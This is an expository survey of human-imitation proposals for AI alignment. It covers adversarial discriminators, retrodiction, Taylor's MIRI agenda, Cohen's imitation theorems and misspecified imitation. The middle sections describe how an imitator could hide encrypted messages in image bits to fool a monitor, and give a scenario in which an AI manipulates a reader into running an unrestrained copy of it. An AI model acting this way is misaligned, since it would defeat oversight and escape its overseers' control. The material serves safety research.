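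The explanations that Christiano wanted from the expert would help here, and an Arbital post points out that they need not be in ordinary language. A Go program could learn to copy both the expert's moves and the expert's judgments about which groups of stones will survive. Another option was to train one system to propose and defend moves, and another to criticize them. A human would sometimes take each role, and the discriminator would compare human and machine in both. These approaches require unusual training data, and Christiano expected to pay thousands of dollars for it even in a small research project.

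### Requiring a correct answer as well

An AI that copies a person exactly will also fail at whatever the person fails at. To get better answers, *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* (2016) proposed that the imitator should both produce a solution with a better than 50% chance of being acceptable and make it look like a human's. The discriminator would assume that the solution was correct, so that solving a very hard problem would not by itself suggest that the answer came from a machine. The discriminator would also have more computing power than the imitator, to make it harder to fool.

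The plan simplified one of Armstrong's. In *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong imagines a concealed box containing an AI and a whole brain emulation of a person. If the AI sends no message, the emulation sends one. The operators want advice that will earn them ten million dollars in a year. The emulation, given three weeks of subjective time, has a 0.1% chance of producing such advice, while the AI is almost certain to. If the operators earn the money, they have strong evidence that the AI wrote the message.

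Armstrong excluded that evidence by requiring the AI to leave no further sign that it was switched on, given that the advice worked. The AI therefore has to send a message that the emulation had at least a 0.01% chance of sending. Armstrong argued that three weeks is too short for the emulation to devise a message that would take over the universe, so the AI wouldn't send one either. A commenter suggested dropping the emulation and training the AI on the large amount of existing human writing, which is close to what the 2016 post proposed.

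Christiano replied that the goal of being correct was redundant. If the discriminator compares the imitator's solutions with successful human solutions, the imitator has to succeed to pass. Developers can get the same effect by training only on cases where the human solved the problem. If the human has almost no chance of solving it, the method won't produce a good answer even with the added goal. Christiano also objected that the goal gave the system something to optimize besides resemblance to a human, and preferred to improve performance by copying a person who has AI assistants.

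Christiano's version is simpler, but selecting successes also changes which behavior the system copies. If Armstrong's emulation has a 0.1% chance of success, and one message in 100,000 describes a fraud that always makes the money, then the fraud makes up 1% of successful messages, because 0.00001 divided by 0.001 is 0.01. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly worried that accepting less probable advice would make it more effective but also more likely to cause something like a market crash. The premise that the user would not cause a catastrophe then has to hold for the user's rare successes, which may be less cautious than the user's ordinary work. The problem shrinks if the human succeeds often. At a 50% success rate, selection can at most double the share of fraudulent plans.

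Another commenter asked how the discriminator would have judged AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional Go player, if an AI had submitted it as a solution a year earlier. The post's author answered that AlphaGo used known methods and was well within human ability. That is easier to say in hindsight, because a breakthrough has no earlier human examples to compare it with, so the discriminator has to estimate what people could have invented.

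### How adversarial imitation has performed

In the Arbital post, Christiano said it would be interesting to see Abbeel and Ng's method with neural networks in place of the support vector machine. Ho and Ermon published such a method, called GAIL, in June 2016. The usual alternative was behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each situation separately. Its small errors add up. If a car trained this way drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches positions the expert was never in, where the training data gives no guidance, and it drifts further.

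Ho and Ermon had the discriminator examine pairs of a situation and an action, drawn from runs of the learner's current policy and from the expert's demonstrations. A learner that drifts towards the kerb enters situations that never appear in the demonstrations, so the discriminator can detect the drift. *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes each round as updating the discriminator on the new runs, then updating the policy with a method that limits how much it changes at once. Exactly matching the demonstrations would be a poor objective when there are only a few, because the learner would have to avoid every situation the expert had not happened to visit.

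Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on simulated physical tasks such as making a jointed figure walk. It beat the competing methods by a wide margin and reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every test. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls GAIL perhaps one of the most influential works in the field. But the tests measured how well the learner did the task, and a learner can walk as fast as the expert with a visibly different gait.

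Adversarial training was harder to apply to text than to images. Training an image generator relies on calculating how the discriminator's estimate would change if a pixel were slightly darker, but a word cannot be changed slightly in that way. Researchers therefore used the estimate as a reward for reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and colleagues trained a chatbot this way on dialogue from film subtitles. Human judges preferred its single replies to a baseline system's in 62% of comparisons and preferred the baseline's in 18%. The researchers also had to keep training the chatbot directly on human replies, because the discriminator's reward alone gave it too little guidance.

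Many of the early successes disappeared when Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (*Language GANs Falling Short*, 2018) checked how varied the text was. Earlier researchers had mostly measured quality, and a program could get a perfect score on some of their measures by repeating one good sentence. Users can trade variety for quality in any language model by lowering its temperature, which makes it favour its most probable words.

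One comparison used artificial text from a known source, which made it possible to calculate exactly how probable each sample was under that source. Lower scores were better. Four adversarial systems scored between 6.91 and 8.74. A model trained only to predict the next word beat all four, scoring 5.50, when sampled at a temperature of 0.4. At the normal temperature it scored 9.40, which made adversarial training appear better.

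Caccia and colleagues then built their own adversarial system from the best published techniques and tried 300 configurations of it, compared with a sixth as many for the ordinary model. On real text, the ordinary model offered a better combination of quality and variety across the temperatures they tested. It also needed less compute and was easier to train. Its training objective was essentially retrodiction, the simpler of Taylor's two methods, so that method was ahead for text in 2018. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap with a system whose text was slightly more consistent overall but less consistent from one word to the next.

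Discriminators have since become more useful for improving models that already write well. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Tianzhu Ye, Li Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to tell a small model's answers from those of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. They used its scores as the small model's reward and kept training the discriminator as the small model improved. A 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained this way, came close to GPT-5-Chat in an automatic evaluation of chat answers. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it could in principle copy a person. But a person can write only a few dozen sample answers a day, while GPT-5-Chat can supply as many as the developers will pay for.

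## Robust human imitation in MIRI's 2016 research agenda

In 2016 nobody knew what a good score from a discriminator or from retrodiction would guarantee about an imitator's later behaviour. Taylor and colleagues made this a research problem in section 2.2 of the MIRI agenda. They asked for a measurable objective on which closer imitation of a human scores better, and for an accompanying statistical guarantee.

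### The target and the guarantee

Taylor and colleagues came to imitation from a different problem, that of giving a system an aligned objective. They thought writing a fully aligned objective by hand was probably impossibly difficult. A system that learns its objective might do no better, because it could learn one that resembles ours but differs in some case nobody has found yet. One precaution is to have the system stop and ask a human operator whenever its training data leave the right action unclear. They took this precaution to its limit and made consulting the human the whole objective, so that the system should "do what a trusted human would have done" if given some time to think.

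They argued, citing Christiano, that a system that optimizes this target correctly does no worse than the trusted human would have done with the AI's capabilities. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a person who suddenly has such capabilities is in the kind of unfamiliar position that worried Wei Dai. "Correctly" also has to exclude some drastic readings, such as operating on the human's brain to find out what they would have done.

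To make the problem precise, Taylor and colleagues imagined a system A that answers a series of questions. In each round, it receives a question *x* in ordinary language and must produce an answer *y* like one a particular human would give. It can learn from a large set of that person's earlier answers, paired with the questions, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*xₙ*, *yₙ*). In the Parkinson's example, *x* might ask which of three compounds to test first, and *y* would be the lead scientist's one-paragraph answer. They wanted a statistical guarantee that A would eventually and robustly generate good answers. "Good" is slightly inaccurate, since a faithful copy of the scientist gives bad answers wherever the scientist does.

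The agenda's introduction gives an example of how strong the guarantee should be: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." This kind of guarantee had a precedent in the KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning framework. A KWIK learner keeps a list of plausible hypotheses, answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old story about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers noticed that it had learned to recognize the weather, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days. A KWIK learner would have kept both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses. If shown an American tank in sunshine, it would find that the two give different answers and ask a human, whose answer would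 eliminate one of them. Because the learner asks only a limited number of times, it eventually behaves well without help.

The guarantee holds only if one hypothesis on the list is correct, and efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple lists. As far as Taylor and colleagues knew, nobody had studied which tasks a machine can copy from a human with any guarantee. They also doubted that imitation would scale to tasks like designing a jet engine, partly because of the resources needed to model a person in detail.

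### What a discriminator can notice

Taylor's page *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares adversarial training with retrodiction. One advantage of a discriminator is that it can detect when an imitator is failing outright. Suppose the human always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. Solving a puzzle may take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes 27 quick inspections, one for each row, column and box, so even a discriminator that couldn't solve the puzzle can catch every wrong grid. Another advantage is that if some efficient program imitates the human well, the imitator can get a good score by becoming that program, without having to explain or justify its answers.

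The discriminator has to be able to detect the imitator's mistakes. Taylor and colleagues warn that if it can detect errors in grammar but not in content, training will only make the answers grammatical. For example, an imitator asked about a drug might write a fluent paragraph that gets the dose wrong by a factor of ten. A better discriminator would fix this, because anyone who knows the drug can see the error.

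Plagiarism is harder to catch. The agenda's next section, on how a human can oversee a machine, describes a system that is trained to write novels but copies an existing one, rewriting it just enough to defeat a text search. A reader with both books open would see the copying at once, but has to know which book to open. With ten million candidates and ten minutes per comparison, checking them all would take about 190 years, whereas the system needed only one book to copy. Even a reader smarter than the system would have to do this search.

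Christiano had suggested that the system produce a report with each piece of work to help the overseer judge it. For a novel, the report could list the books the novel borrows from, so the overseer would need only a few comparisons to check for copying. But the system would have to report truthfully even when this lowered the novel's score. The overseer would also have to know what to ask for, and a list of sources wouldn't reveal a message hidden in the text.

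### A hidden message in a picture of a cat

Steganography is the practice of hiding the fact that a message exists. In the agenda's example, system A generates pictures of cats, and system B checks that A isn't using them to send messages to system C.

A greyscale picture stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, which takes eight binary digits. Brightness 200 is 11001000 and brightness 201 is 11001001, and no one can see the difference. A can therefore set the last digit of each pixel freely. In a picture with a million pixels, those digits can store 125,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words of English.

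If A wrote plain text there, B would find it. But C has published a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and kept the private key needed to decrypt it. A encrypts its message with the public key and writes the result into the final digits. The output of a good encryption system looks random to anyone without the private key, and Taylor and colleagues assume that the final digits of an honest cat picture look random too. B has only the public key, so it has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart, even if it is more intelligent than A.

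By the earlier definition, the imitator is indistinguishable from an honest source relative to every test that anyone can feasibly run. A discriminator with unlimited time could break the encryption. If this takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a computer performing a trillion steps a second would need about 10¹⁹ years, whereas A encrypted the message in a fraction of a second.

Christiano generalized this in the comments on *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, arguing that an imitator needs to pick only one change to alter a distribution in some important way, while a discriminator has to consider every possible alteration to detect it. The same problem arises in text, where an imitator could encode digits in its choice between "big" and "large".

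One could let the discriminator inspect the imitator's internal state to see how it chose the digits. A commenter on one of Taylor's forum posts thought this was the best hope when a system is trained for human approval, but pointed out that it can't work in the adversarial game, because the internal state would immediately reveal that the imitator isn't human.

### Whether anyone would be there to read it

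Taylor had raised the problem in the same LessWrong thread. The post's author answered that the discriminator's extra computing power should let it catch such tricks. Taylor replied that the discriminator would need exponentially more computing power. The author then objected that people have no reason to exchange encrypted messages with the AI, and that if the AI asked for encryption or gave out a public key, it would be an obvious sign of deception.

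Taylor replied with a scenario in which the AI doesn't need to ask for anything. The AI reads the internet, where Bob's public key is easy to find and where some of the AI's own output ends up. Bob thinks the AI may have sent him something useful, such as stock tips, so he tries his private key on the last digits of its images. The AI has predicted that someone like Bob will do this and has encrypted a message for him. The message contains real stock tips and text that manipulates Bob into running a copy of the AI without restraints.

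Taylor conceded that having to pass as human makes the AI's task harder, but compared the scheme to keeping an AI in a sealed box and expected it to work only up to a limited level of capability. The agenda similarly rejects any solution that critically depends on the system failing to think of a particular strategy.

The author called the scenario "really really unlikely". The AI would have to produce large image files, know that someone intended to decode them, and evade statistical tests, which are possible because the last digits of real images are not perfectly random. If the risk were serious, a small group could use the AI and publish nothing.

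The objection about statistical tests has become weaker. Scientific American has since reported on an algorithm that hides messages in realistic text, images or audio with perfect security, meaning that an outside observer cannot discover them. Human-made content is too unpredictable for this, but an AI system can calculate the probabilities of its own output. An image generator already needs random digits to choose among possible images. If it uses the digits of an encrypted message instead, its images are as realistic as before, whatever the statistics of real photographs.

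Bob's motive is easy to believe, but the AI's is less clear. Christiano pointed out that the problem seemed to matter mainly if the system had some goal besides imitation, as it did in the post's design. Adversarial training neither rewards nor penalises a pure imitator for writing to Bob, and Christiano would have preferred a method that actively discourages behaviour nobody asked for.

### Scoring the human's answer

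Retrodiction scores an imitator by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. An imitator loses 3 bits if that probability was 1/8, and 10 bits if it was 1/1024. Taylor chose the name because the imitator must be able to show, in hindsight, that the answer was likely.

Nobody examines the imitator's own pictures, so the imitator has no judge to deceive. Suppose every picture it would generate contains a message to C, and each message starts with a standard 100-bit greeting so that C can recognize it. Only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of final digits decrypts to something with that greeting, so the human's next photograph almost certainly doesn't have one of those patterns. The imitator has therefore given the photograph a probability of zero, and its loss is infinite, which can be calculated without the private key.

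Taylor's page lists the advantage simply as "No steganography problem". This is true of an imitator with the best possible score, since only an exact match with the human achieves it. But the penalty for rare messages is tiny. An imitator that hides a message in one picture out of a hundred loses log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits per picture. At one picture in a million, the loss is about a millionth of a bit per picture, which is too small to detect with any realistic amount of training data.

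The disadvantage is that the score doesn't show how good the imitator is in absolute terms. Its average loss is

H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence of the imitator from the person and H(P) is the person's own unpredictability, which even a perfect imitator can't avoid. Developers see only the sum. Take a Sudoku with 51 empty squares, and an imitator that fills each one with a random digit from 1 to 9. It loses 51 × log₂ 9, or about 162 bits. Now suppose the person writes down the results of 162 coin tosses. The best possible imitator also loses 162 bits. The same score is hopeless in one case and perfect in the other. With a Sudoku, developers can at least work out that the answer is fully determined. Nobody knows how unpredictable a scientist's research plans are.

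The two methods fail in different ways, so developers might benefit from using both. A discriminator could check the grids, while retrodiction could discourage hidden messages.

### Tasks that are easy to do and hard to retrodict

Taylor's other concern was the amount of computation. A program that can efficiently do what a human does may not be able to efficiently show that the human's answer was likely.

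For example, suppose a person picks two three-digit primes at random and writes down their product. An imitator can easily do the same. But to earn a retrodiction score, it has to calculate how likely the person's number was. If the number is 64,777, the imitator must factor it into 211 × 307. There are 143 three-digit primes, and the person could have picked these two in either order, so the probability is 2/143² and the loss is 13.3 bits.

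The imitator can still quickly find two 300-digit primes and multiply them, but no published method can factor the 600-digit product in a practical amount of time. The imitator therefore can't calculate the probability of the person's answer, even though it can do exactly what the person does.

An imitator that cannot factor could spread its probability evenly over all the numbers of that length. Its loss would then be about 1,993 bits per answer, compared with about 1,973 for an imitator that could factor. The difference is only 1%, but half of the numbers it generates would be even, which the person's never are. A discriminator would catch those by checking the last digit.

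Taylor tried to reduce the difficulty in a post on the Alignment Forum, *a possible training procedure for human imitators*. In the simplest version, an AI predicts each binary digit of the human's answer from the digits before it. It then imitates the human by drawing digits one at a time from its own predictions. Language models work similarly, with pieces of words in place of digits. Taylor noted that predicting the digits may be harder than producing an answer that merely looks human, as in the example with the primes.

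The extended version lets the imitator use auxiliary data *A*, from which a fixed function produces the answer. *A* might be the grammatical structure of a sentence, and in the product example it is the pair of primes. In training, the imitator sees the person's answer and proposes values of *A* that would have produced it, with probabilities *q*(*A*). Its model also assigns each value the probability *p*(*A*) that it had before the answer was seen. Averaging *p*(*A*)/*q*(*A*) over the proposals gives a lower bound on the probability of the answer.

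For 64,777, an imitator that proposes the factors 211 and 307 in both orders equally often gets the correct probability, 2/143². If it always proposes 211 first, it gets 1/143² and loses 14.3 bits instead of 13.3. The estimate never exceeds the imitator's true probability, so it can't gain by making bad proposals. If it can't find the factors, it has nothing to propose.

A commenter remarked that this closely resembles a variational autoencoder, in which one learned part generates data from hidden variables and another infers the hidden variables from the data. Taylor and colleagues thought such models were a particularly promising way to train imitators. But they warned that variational autoencoders can efficiently imitate a human only by using "reversible" algorithms, which they called a fairly strict limitation. A generative adversarial model can in principle use any algorithm, because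 it does not have to work backwards from its output.

The agenda refers to earlier work on vision and other problems of inference for the meaning of "reversible". In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) considered what determines how bright a grey patch looks. Light falls on a surface, the surface reflects some of it, and a noisy sensor records the result. They trained a program to work backwards from the recorded brightness to the true brightness, and then to the surface and the light. With more training examples, its guesses approach the correct probabilities.

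The guesses have to be consistent with each other. A grey patch can be dark paper in bright light or pale paper in dim light, and a program that guesses paper and light separately will often combine dark paper with dim light, which would have looked black. Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2017) showed in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* how to preserve all such dependencies when reversing a model. This makes the backward steps accurate where a program can learn them. It doesn't make factoring any easier, because there are no partial clues in the product of two huge primes to work back from.

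Taylor and colleagues asked whether adding the right information could make an irreversible task reversible. It clearly can in the primes example. If the person writes down the two factors next to the product, the imitator only has to predict the factors and can then multiply them. It is harder to see what extra information to ask for when a scientist recommends an experiment after a week of thought, since much of that thinking leaves no record.

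### Yudkowsky on discriminators for a simulated brain

Yudkowsky gave his views on discriminators in *Faithful simulation* (14 April 2016), which discusses a more literal kind of human copy. He asked how to tell an AI to scan a person's brain and run a simulation that doesn't go mad. An exact simulation is out of the question because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences would grow. Some differences therefore have to be acceptable, but not, for example, a small systematic error in simulating serotonin that turns the person into a psychopath.

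Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid testing millions of whole simulated brains, since each might be a person, created for the test and then killed. He preferred to check small pieces, such as neurons or a pair of cortical columns, and infer that the whole simulation is faithful.

Christiano replied on Arbital that a natural standard would be for a modeller to try to fool an equally competent distinguisher that sees only the inputs and outputs. The distinguisher would have to learn to detect the differences that matter. He thought this was probably easy when the AI is powerful and the difference is really important, but expected Yudkowsky to consider it far too hard to rely on.

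In a comment of 17 April 2016, Yudkowsky was more hopeful. He called the approach promising and said that the success of adversarial training in neural networks was a reason to think it might work. He then listed three ways it could fail.

1. The AI might confuse having no differences with knowing of none, and in effect arrange not to learn about the inconvenient ones.
2. If a limited AI tests only small pieces of the brain, it may miss small errors that add up to an 80% probability of schizophrenia.
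3. An equally smart adversary might always be able to tell the simulation from the brain, especially if the simulation runs fast enough to be worth having. The test would then fail good and bad simulations alike.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every simulated synapse releases 0.1% too much serotonin and that natural variation between synapses is about 5%. In a sample of a hundred synapses, the average varies by chance by about 0.5%, five times the error. In a sample of a million, it varies by about 0.005%, so the error is 20 times the typical chance variation. The tests that Yudkowsky considered ethically safe, which use small pieces, are therefore the most likely to miss the error.

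Christiano agreed that the last problem was a big one, though it disappears for some tasks, such as those with a one-bit output. It would leave an imitator with little to learn from, since a discriminator that is always right gives a crude copy and an excellent one the same worst possible score. Yudkowsky thought this could be fixed, but perhaps not trivially. Christiano added the opposite problem, that an equally smart discriminator can fail to tell a poor simulation from a good one, and gave steganography as the example.

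### What theorists have proved since

A 2021 theorem by Cohen and colleagues comes closest to the guarantee the agenda asked for. The theorem's imitator acts only in ways that all its remaining models of the human allow. It resembles a KWIK learner, but its models give probabilities, and it can act even when they partly disagree.

The imitator ranks its models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The imitator keeps the second, because 0.3 is a third of 0.9, and drops the third, because 0.1 is a tenth of the total. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. If the first model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.7, the imitator says "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability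 0.1. It asks the human with the remaining probability of 0.2.

Let θₜ be the probability that it asks in round *t*. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of θₜ³ over all rounds, for ever, is at most

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight that the correct model had at the start. Since the sum is finite, the imitator has to ask less and less often, though it may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million rounds.

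The guarantee also depends on the correct model never being dropped, which has a probability of at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α makes this more likely but makes the bound on questions much worse. With two possible actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the correct model is kept with at least 99% probability, but s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. The bound would therefore allow the imitator to ask the human in each of the first 48 billion billion rounds. In the travel agency simulation, it needed only a few hundred questions. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest starting with a run of decisions made entirely by the human, which would usually raise the correct model's weight quickly.

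If the correct model survives, and the world responds to the imitator's actions as it does to the human's, the KL divergence between the two histories grows no faster than *t* to the power 2/3, so the divergence per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem bounds D(imitator‖human), the measure on which the imitator that always answered "yes" did well. An imitator can satisfy this bound without doing some of the things the human does, but not if it does things the human never would. This order of the two distributions is better for preventing disasters than the reverse order, which retrodiction uses.

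This implies a bound on disasters. If the human would cause some bad event within *t* rounds with a very small probability p, the probability that the imitator causes it while the correct model is still on its list is at most roughly t²s/(log 1/p)³. The bound is very weak in practice because s is enormous.

Earlier theorems gave more usable numbers but assumed that the world restarts. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. In one such result, a learner that errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters can have an error rate of up to T²ε in episodes of T steps, because each mistake can lead to situations the expert never met. With 100 steps and one error in 10,000, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. A better training method reduces the bound to Tε, or 0.01 in this example, if the learner can recover from its mistakes.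 None of these results would apply to a copy of a sales representative writing to clients, because the representative can't restart a relationship.

All of this still assumes that one model on the list is exactly right, as KWIK learning did. Cohen and colleagues thought it plausible that an imitator would be safe if the closest model on its list rarely caused bad events, but they did not prove it. Cohen and Hutter returned to the subject in 2025 and answered arguments against imitation, but they did not offer a stronger theorem. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) belongs to a line of theory that drops the assumption and studies learners that cannot match the expert.

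## What imitation means when the machine cannot match the human

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the system can do what the human does. Christiano thought most realistic systems would be unable to, at least in any rich domain, because people and machines are good at different things. A machine that beats people at most of a job may still be unable to copy the rest. *Against mimicry* makes this its main objection to the copycat and illustrates it with a robot learning to stack blocks.

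### The robot that learns to fail

In 95% of trials the human stacks the blocks in about three seconds. In the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail, and its collapses look almost exactly like the human's.

Anyone watching would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Christiano pointed out that, for many natural definitions of the "best" copy, the best copy fails every time. This can be checked with a model in which the robot fails with probability *q* and stacks slowly with probability 1 − *q*, and its collapses are identical to the human's.

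| Measure | Never fails | Fails 5% of the time | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and human do the same thing | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| D(robot‖human) | infinite | infinite | 4.3 bits |
| D(human‖robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1 bit | 0.95 bits | 0.855 bits |
| Best discriminator's accuracy, one trial | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Best discriminator's accuracy, one trial from each | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |

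The robot's outcome matches the human's only when both fail, which has probability 0.05*q*. The human never stacks slowly, so D(robot‖human) is infinite if the robot ever does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

D(human‖robot), the measure behind retrodiction, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks fast, which the human does. To compare the robot's options, suppose it stacks fast by luck once in a million trials. The divergence is then 18.86 bits if it fails 5% of the time and 18.65 bits if it fails nearly always. The robot's failure rate, *q*, affects the divergence only through the term −0.05 log₂ *q*, so the divergence is smallest when the robot fails as often as possible.

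The one-trial discriminator is the exception. It attributes fast stacks to the human and slow ones to the robot, so only collapses are ambiguous. Once the robot fails at least as often as the human, the discriminator is most accurate if it attributes every collapse to the robot. It is then wrong only about the human's collapses, which are 2.5% of all trials. A robot that fails 5% of the time therefore does as well as one that always fails. In Christiano's version of the game, the discriminator sees one trial from each player and has to guess only when both fail, so the robot does best by always failing.

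Everyone wants the robot to stack successfully, even if slowly, but the human never stacks slowly. All these measures compare how often the human and the robot do each thing, so none of them rewards the robot for a slow stack.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a second example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot learn to collect. The discriminator may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. The learner, rewarded for getting stars, then chases them and scores very few points. It might have scored as well as the human by ignoring the stars.

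### What happens to the safety guarantee

The robot that always fails strictly satisfies the rule "never does anything you wouldn't do", while the slow stacker breaks it in nearly every trial. Christiano concluded that this kind of imitator offers no guarantee of following the rule, and that nobody should want such a guarantee. The system's behavior will depend on how it approximates an objective it cannot meet.

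The loss matters for safety as well as usefulness. A perfect copy causes accidents at the same rate as its user, but the failing robot does every time what the human does in one trial out of 20. A collapsed pile of blocks is harmless. But if a machine imitated a pharmacist who dispenses the wrong dose in one case out of 20, and the wrong dose was the part it could copy, it would dispense the wrong dose every time.

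A better robot arm would not always solve the problem, because a learner with a good body can still fall short if its model is too small, it has seen too few examples, or its training got stuck. Christiano later explained that he had mostly been thinking of amplification, where the imitator has to copy a person who has AI assistants. That person becomes harder to copy as the assistants improve.

### Cohen's reply

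Michael Cohen replied in 2019 that he didn't see why an approximation of optimal prediction wouldn't do what we want. He agreed that an imitator could fail as the robot does if it had too little data or approximated badly, but argued that it would learn every human ability it was able to learn. He said that wanting the robot simply to solve the task was wishing for safe general AI. If somebody found a more capable design that was also safe, it would be better than imitation.

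The claim about learning is true of the robot but doesn't help it. A perfect predictor would expect the human to stack quickly with 95% probability and to knock the stack over with 5%. The robot can't stack that quickly, so the only human behavior it can learn is failing.

The problem shrinks as the robot improves. Suppose practice lets it stack in three seconds half the time. It then scores best on Cohen's preferred measure, D(human‖robot), by stacking fast in half the trials and failing in the other half. If it can stack fast 90% of the time, it fails 10% of the time, and at 95% it matches the human. But the best score never involves stacking slowly, so a robot nearly as good as the human still fails more often than it needs to.

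A system that produces text can attempt things it can't accomplish. Suppose a mathematician, asked to prove a statement, succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise writes "I don't know". A language model too weak to find the proofs can still learn how often the mathematician starts one. Retrodiction rewards it for matching that frequency, so it starts a proof 95% of the time and gets it wrong. Adversarial training with a discriminator that can check proofs pushes it towards always writing "I don't know". Neither behavior matches the mathematician's, but always writing "I don't know" is much safer to rely on.

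The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2021 asks the human for help when its models differ on what the human would do. This wouldn't help the robot, because its models may all predict that the human would stack the blocks in three seconds. The robot then wouldn't ask for help, even though it can't do the same.

Approximate prediction also has weaker guarantees than the reply suggests. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn to predict a sequence one word or action at a time. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))², which runs from 0 to 2. In the blocks example, this distance is 1.9 for the robot that fails 5% of the time and 1.55 for the one that always fails, so the robot that always fails again has the lower error. If one of the learner's possible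 models matches the source exactly, the error shrinks with more data, however long the sequences are.

If none of the models available to the learner matches the human, the usual training method can do arbitrarily badly when some of those models give zero probability to things that happen. Even without zeros, the error can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. Over a thousand steps, a learner whose best available model has an error of 0.0001 could end up with a model whose error is on the order of 0.1. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this growth in general. Another kind of method can, but it is impractical to compute.

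Cohen's stronger objection was that Christiano was asking for more than imitation. A system that stacks the blocks slowly is departing from the human's behaviour to get a better result, so it needs some standard of "better".

### Falling back to maximization

Christiano thought the most obvious response was to let the robot maximize something after all. It could use inverse reinforcement learning, or choose the actions a human rater would score highest for reproducing the intended behaviour. Either way, it would probably stack the blocks slowly. Christiano called this response sensible and the only one that anybody really understood at the time. He still hoped to avoid the dangers of maximization, so he thought it was worth trying to repair direct imitation, for example by having the human slow down.

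Later work on imitation in robotics shows how much the first option depends on the choice of standard. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* mentions a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball that can't jump like a person and should learn a layup instead. The general approach is to consider a class of possible rewards and choose the behaviour with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the expert across that class.

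If the only reward on the list is for a standing tower, the block-stacking robot should never fail. Suppose a second reward is added, in case speed matters, for finishing within five seconds whether or not the tower stands. The human averages 0.95 on the first reward and 1 on the second. If the robot can finish in time only by knocking over the tower, and does so in a fraction *q* of its trials, it averages 1 − *q* and *q*. Its shortfalls are *q* − 0.05 and 1 − *q*, and the larger of the two is smallest when *q* is 0.525. Adding the speed reward therefore leads the robot to knock over the tower in more than half its trials.

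The robot also has to practise, because demonstrations alone don't show which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. In one experiment in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Starting practice from points along that route helped little, because the ant could never reach some of them. It learned faster when it started from points on a route it could take. However, those points came from the best policy available to the ant, so a good solution was already known.

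Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, drop the goal of matching the expert's distribution. A mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and a student needs only one. They assume the true rule for scoring answers is on a known list of candidates, but make no assumption about how the expert chooses among good answers. Under that assumption, maximizing likelihood, which is what retrodiction does, can fail. Their method learns to answer nearly as well as the expert, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

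If the rule is that any standing tower is correct, the robot can stack slowly and still be correct. But if the list also contains the rule "the tower stands within five seconds", the demonstrations don't show which rule is right, because the human builds every tower in three seconds. The designers have to either know that speed doesn't matter or ask.

Developers of language models have largely adopted Christiano's fallback. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models with reinforcement learning, explains that imitation can teach anything one can demonstrate but nothing that one can "only judge". A human who only ever stacks fast can judge slow stacking but does not demonstrate it. The account still recommends starting with imitation, because its search agent had to learn the format of the task from examples before it produced any well-formed output that could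 be graded in reinforcement learning.

With the usual penalty for deviating from the imitator, the robot would go back to failing if the imitator were a perfect model of the human. If the imitator wrongly gives slow stacking a 1% probability, always stacking slowly incurs a penalty of only 6.6 bits, which a large enough reward will outweigh.

So the robot can behave well only because of the same kind of error that allows actions the human would refuse to take. That 1% mistake adds less than 0.015 bits to the imitator's divergence from the human, so nobody is likely to notice it. Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that an imitator can be very close to the human, and an agent very close to the imitator, while the agent's divergence from the human is infinite.

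### Copying only some features

Taylor's (2016) fix, in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, was to keep imitation but choose which aspects of the human's behaviour to copy. Taylor presented this mainly as a way to improve efficiency, since an imitator trained by the usual methods spends effort on every aspect, including those nobody cares about.

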